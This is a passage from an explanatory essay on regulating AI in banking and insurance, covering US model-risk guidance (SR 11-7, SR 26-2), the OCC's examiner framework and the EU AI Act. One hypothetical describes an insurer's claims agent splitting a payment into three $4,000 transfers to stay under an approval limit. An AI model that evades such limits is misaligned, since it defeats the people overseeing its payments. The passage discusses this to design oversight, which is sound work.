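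The insurer has no such protection, so it should try to negotiate a contract that makes each party responsible for the losses it can control. The vendor could accept a higher liability limit for losses caused by model changes it made without notice, since only the vendor can prevent those. The insurer would remain responsible for losses caused by the permissions and payment limits it chose. But a vendor with thousands of customers can't promise $2 billion to each of them, because one fault could bring all the claims at once. Most of a very large loss would therefore stay with the insurer, so it should limit its possible loss from any single fault to what its own capital can cover, without counting on recovering money from others.

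## Fitting AI into existing regulation

The insurer can decide how much it is willing to lose, but a regulator may want to influence that decision. Regulators also have to choose between extending old rules and writing new ones. American bank supervisors have mostly extended theirs, as the rebuttable presumption would suggest, while the European Union has written a new law. In both places, the rules regulators started with did not fit general-purpose models.

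### Fifteen years of guidance on model risk

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital they need. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued detailed guidance on managing the risks of these models. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, defined a model as a method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. According to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks were to review each model at least once a year, and the board or its delegates were to review the bank's model policies just as often.

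On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no schedule for reviews, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The effort a bank spends on a model should depend on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A model that sets interest rates on $20 billion of mortgages would get a much closer review than one that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch.

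A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover older kinds of machine learning, such as a program that gives each card payment a fraud score, but not an agent that reads a customer's emails and decides whether to refund the payment. Banks still have to control such an agent under their general risk practices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected those practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

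The old guidance did not fit these systems well either. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it accepted inputs based on opinion or description only if the output was a number. A system that writes letters refusing claims would not meet that condition. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to stop applying the guidance to language models, because applying it rigidly was slowing down careful deployment. But it warns of the danger in removing one framework without supplying another, because examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents.

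The legal force of the guidance is also unclear. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, even though the agencies did not call it one. SR 26-2 addresses this by stating that no bank will face criticism merely for departing from it. But a footnote adds that supervisors may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank could therefore face supervisory action over a badly managed model even if it had not broken the guidance.

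### Which of the old methods would work on an agent

Most of the methods in SR 26-2 would work on AI agents after some changes. The agencies would have had good reason to leave agents out if these methods failed on them.

Under the guidance, developers begin with a clear statement of purpose. For a loan model, this might be to estimate the chance that a borrower misses three payments within a year. For the insurer's agent, a purpose such as "settle valid claims" is too vague to test, and it would permit the three payments of $4,000 that avoid the approval limit. A list of permitted actions works better. The insurer could write that the agent may request documents, pay up to $5,000 per claim to the account on the policy, and pass anything else to an employee.

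Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what later happened. Suppose a model predicts that 4 per cent of 10,000 borrowers (400 people) will default, and 520 do. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, so 520 is about six standard deviations above the prediction. The bank would first check whether a recession had made many people default together, then adjust or rebuild the model.

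The insurer can do something similar with payments by having an employee recalculate a sample of them. The rest of the agent's work is harder to check this way. A false promise in a letter can't be compared with a later figure, so a lawyer has to judge the wording. The agent also collects much of the evidence a reviewer would use. If it fails to ask for a second invoice, the claim file still looks complete, and an employee who checks the payment against the file will find it correct. To catch the error, the employee would have to contact some claimants and ask what the agent missed. Credit models have a related gap, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

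Validators also examine whether a model's design makes sense. They might question a loan model that counts the same income twice, but they cannot look for such a mistake in billions of weights. SR 26-2 allows for this by accepting other evidence, including a comparison with other models. That comparison is less reassuring for language models, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. Comparing the agent with experienced claims staff would be safer but would cost more.

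The new guidance, SR 26-2, suits AI better than the old guidance, SR 11-7, on when to validate models. If a vendor replaces a model every month, a bank that does only the yearly review in SR 11-7 checks one version in twelve. SR 26-2 ties the frequency of validation to how often and how much a model changes. It also allows a bank to use a model it urgently needs before validation is complete, provided the bank considers limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A spending cap would be one such limit.

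Banks' reliance on vendors remains a problem. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may never receive a vendor's code or data, but still call it sound practice to understand how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it. SR 11-7 also called for contingency plans in case a vendor's product became unavailable. Sullivan & Cromwell note that SR 26-2 does not explicitly require such plans, although banks now depend more heavily on a few AI vendors.

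The exclusion is therefore easier to defend as a pause than as a finding that the old methods do not work. The agencies presented it partly as a pause. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future".

In 2024, there was little research on how financial firms manage AI risk in practice. For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine practitioners, each from a different organisation in the UK financial sector. The earlier research McGee reviews is divided. Some scholars find that financial firms' frameworks need only specific changes, while others find that software risk processes are unprepared for AI. Nine interviews are too few to settle that disagreement. Few firms in 2024 also had agents that could move money.

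### The OCC's framework for examiners

The gap in federal guidance lasted almost seven months, until the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework on 4 November 2026 to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their ordinary business. The OCC follows Executive Order 14434, published on 2 October, in using "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The term therefore includes even a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, although it usually means AI far beyond human ability.

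The OCC's framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Most components are familiar, such as privacy, cybersecurity, vendors and internal audit. For each, the framework explains what AI might change and what an examiner could look for. One component is model risk management, so the framework suggests using methods for agents that SR 26-2 did not apply to them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that banks may adapt these methods to systems that change quickly, depend on vendors or give different answers to the same input.

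The OCC expects AI to "introduce, amplify or modify" risks within existing categories such as credit and compliance. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses loans adds to credit and compliance risk, and the staff who already manage those risks have to deal with it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks do not have to decide separately how much AI risk they will accept.

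Ratings may depend on the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. The system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

The OCC does not supervise insurers, but the same method works on the systems described earlier. Suppose an examiner sorted them into three tiers.

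| System | Possible consequences | Authority transferred | Human oversight | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll firm's drafting assistant | A wrong reply about someone's pay | None | A clerk reads every draft | Low |
| Insurer's old claims program | Many small payments that break the rules | Pays claims that meet written rules | Staff handle the exceptions | Medium |
| Insurer's claims agent | About $2 billion in the worst scenario | Pays up to $5,000 and writes to claimants | Staff approve larger payments and sample the rest | High |

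The old program ranks above the assistant even though it is the simplest of the three. Hiring somebody to monitor the agent would not improve its rating much. The framework distinguishes people who approve each action beforehand from people who monitor a system and can step in, and Morrison Foerster note that the second group needs a "practical ability to intervene". At 228 claims an hour, one person would have about 16 seconds for each. Holding payments for a day would improve the rating more, because reversibility is another factor a bank may consider.

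The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new expectations for banks, and banks do not have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Still, a bank that knows what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers.

State regulators acted first. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported on 16 September that their umbrella group had published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, many of them well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. A banking group that owns both a national and a state bank may now have to explain the same AI agent under two sets of risk tiers.

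### What a broad category can hide

Keeping AI in the old categories carries risks, as an earlier failure in finance illustrates. In the early 2000s, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), banks, investors and regulators treated everything with the top credit rating, AAA, as low risk. Some of it was sound company debt and some consisted of complicated bundles built from riskier debt, but the products seemed similar enough to share a category. The centre gives this as an example of how a small classification error can persist and grow until it threatens the whole financial system.

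AI errors could go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose a bank uses one general-purpose model in three departments. In a year, the model causes nine losses that staff record as credit risk, eight as compliance risk and seven as operational risk. Each department thinks its number is tolerable, and nobody notices that one model caused all 24. The OCC explicitly does not require banks to add up their AI risk. SR 26-2 recommends looking at models together, including their reliance on common data and methods, but it excludes the general-purpose models for which this matters most.

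Instead of creating a separate risk category, the bank can add a column to its register that names the model behind each loss. It can then keep its existing categories and still count the 24 losses together.

### Europe rates the purpose, then the model

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk uses, required some systems to be identified as AI, and left the rest largely unregulated. The final Act keeps this structure. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose appears on a list that includes hiring, marking exams and judging whether people can repay a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents and make human oversight possible.

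A general-purpose model has no single purpose to check against the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the draft Act, a firm that built a hiring program on such a model would have been responsible for the quality of the training data, although only the model's developer knew what the data were. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, drew attention to this gap. The version they agreed in December 2023 requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models, publish a summary of the training data, adopt a copyright policy, and explain the models' capabilities and limitations to firms that build on them.

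The most capable of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, and their developers have to do more. They must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers usually estimate that number as

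6 × number of weights × number of words or parts of words in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion words or parts of words takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion weights on the same amount of text takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, though the two models might be almost equally capable.

Computing power is a rough measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that required 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would require a quarter as many in 2026. It also doesn't count improvements outside the model, such as better surrounding code. But a developer can calculate it before training begins, and doing so doesn't require interpreting staff surveys or test scores, which METR had to do to estimate how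 fast Anthropic was advancing. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption of danger. A developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it.

The purpose list still governs most applications, but its insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. If the insurer sold car and home policies in the EU, its claims agent would not be high-risk. Even if the agent underpaid 600,000 people, the Act would require little beyond making sure that claimants know they are dealing with AI. A program that recommends the price of one person's health cover would be high-risk even if an employee checked every price. The old claims program would not count as AI, because people wrote its rules.

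### A timetable that moved

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect at different times. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
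| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most duties to disclose AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the list, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

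A company that uses AI to choose job applicants has another year before most of the high-risk rules apply to it. It may have redesigned its product several times since the Commission first drafted the rules.

### Comparing the two

The OCC's method covers a wider range of uses within a bank than the EU Act does. An examiner who asks what losses a system could cause and who can stop it will notice a dangerous agent even if its purpose isn't on a list. But the framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. It imposes no duty on the model's developer and doesn't protect people whom Grok has undressed in a picture. The EU Act covers developers, employers, hospitals and public authorities, but it misses consequential uses that lawmakers did not list. The Commission can add uses without a new law, but only in areas that the list already covers.

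American regulators revise their rules faster than the EU, though not always. They took 15 years to replace SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, then less than seven months to produce a framework for the systems SR 26-2 had left out. They issued SR 26-2 without publishing a draft for comment, which saved time but gave outsiders no chance to find gaps in it. The EU will have taken more than six and a half years to go from a draft AI Act to working rules for most high-risk uses. It moved much faster when the harm was obvious, and its ban on sexual images took effect within a year of Grok producing them in large numbers.

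Neither approach is especially clear. A developer can work out whether its model crosses 10²⁵ calculations, and an employer can see that hiring is on the EU's list, but both may struggle to tell whether an update is a substantial modification. The OCC's framework consists largely of things that a bank "may" or "could" do, so a bank cannot fail it but has no way to be sure it has done enough. The framework also uses "Super Intelligence" for every chatbot, and an employee might reasonably think that a document with that title doesn't cover an ordinary customer-service tool.

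The best argument for the American approach is that supervisors already employ people who know the banks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools to check that AI systems operate safely. They can ask what an agent is permitted to do, how much it has lost recently and when staff last switched it off. They can also change their questions as soon as agents acquire a new ability, while a legislature cannot respond that quickly.

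That argument depends on having examiners, and most companies that use AI have none. The EU's approach is stronger where nobody inspects the firm, and where the firm cannot get the information it needs. A bank can follow every suggestion in SR 26-2 about understanding a vendor's model and still learn very little if the vendor refuses to answer. EU law requires the vendor to describe the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it.

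The insurer can use parts of both. It can rate its agent by consequences, authority and oversight, regardless of which lists include it. It can also ask its vendor for the documents the EU Act requires, which a vendor selling the same model in Europe has to write anyway.
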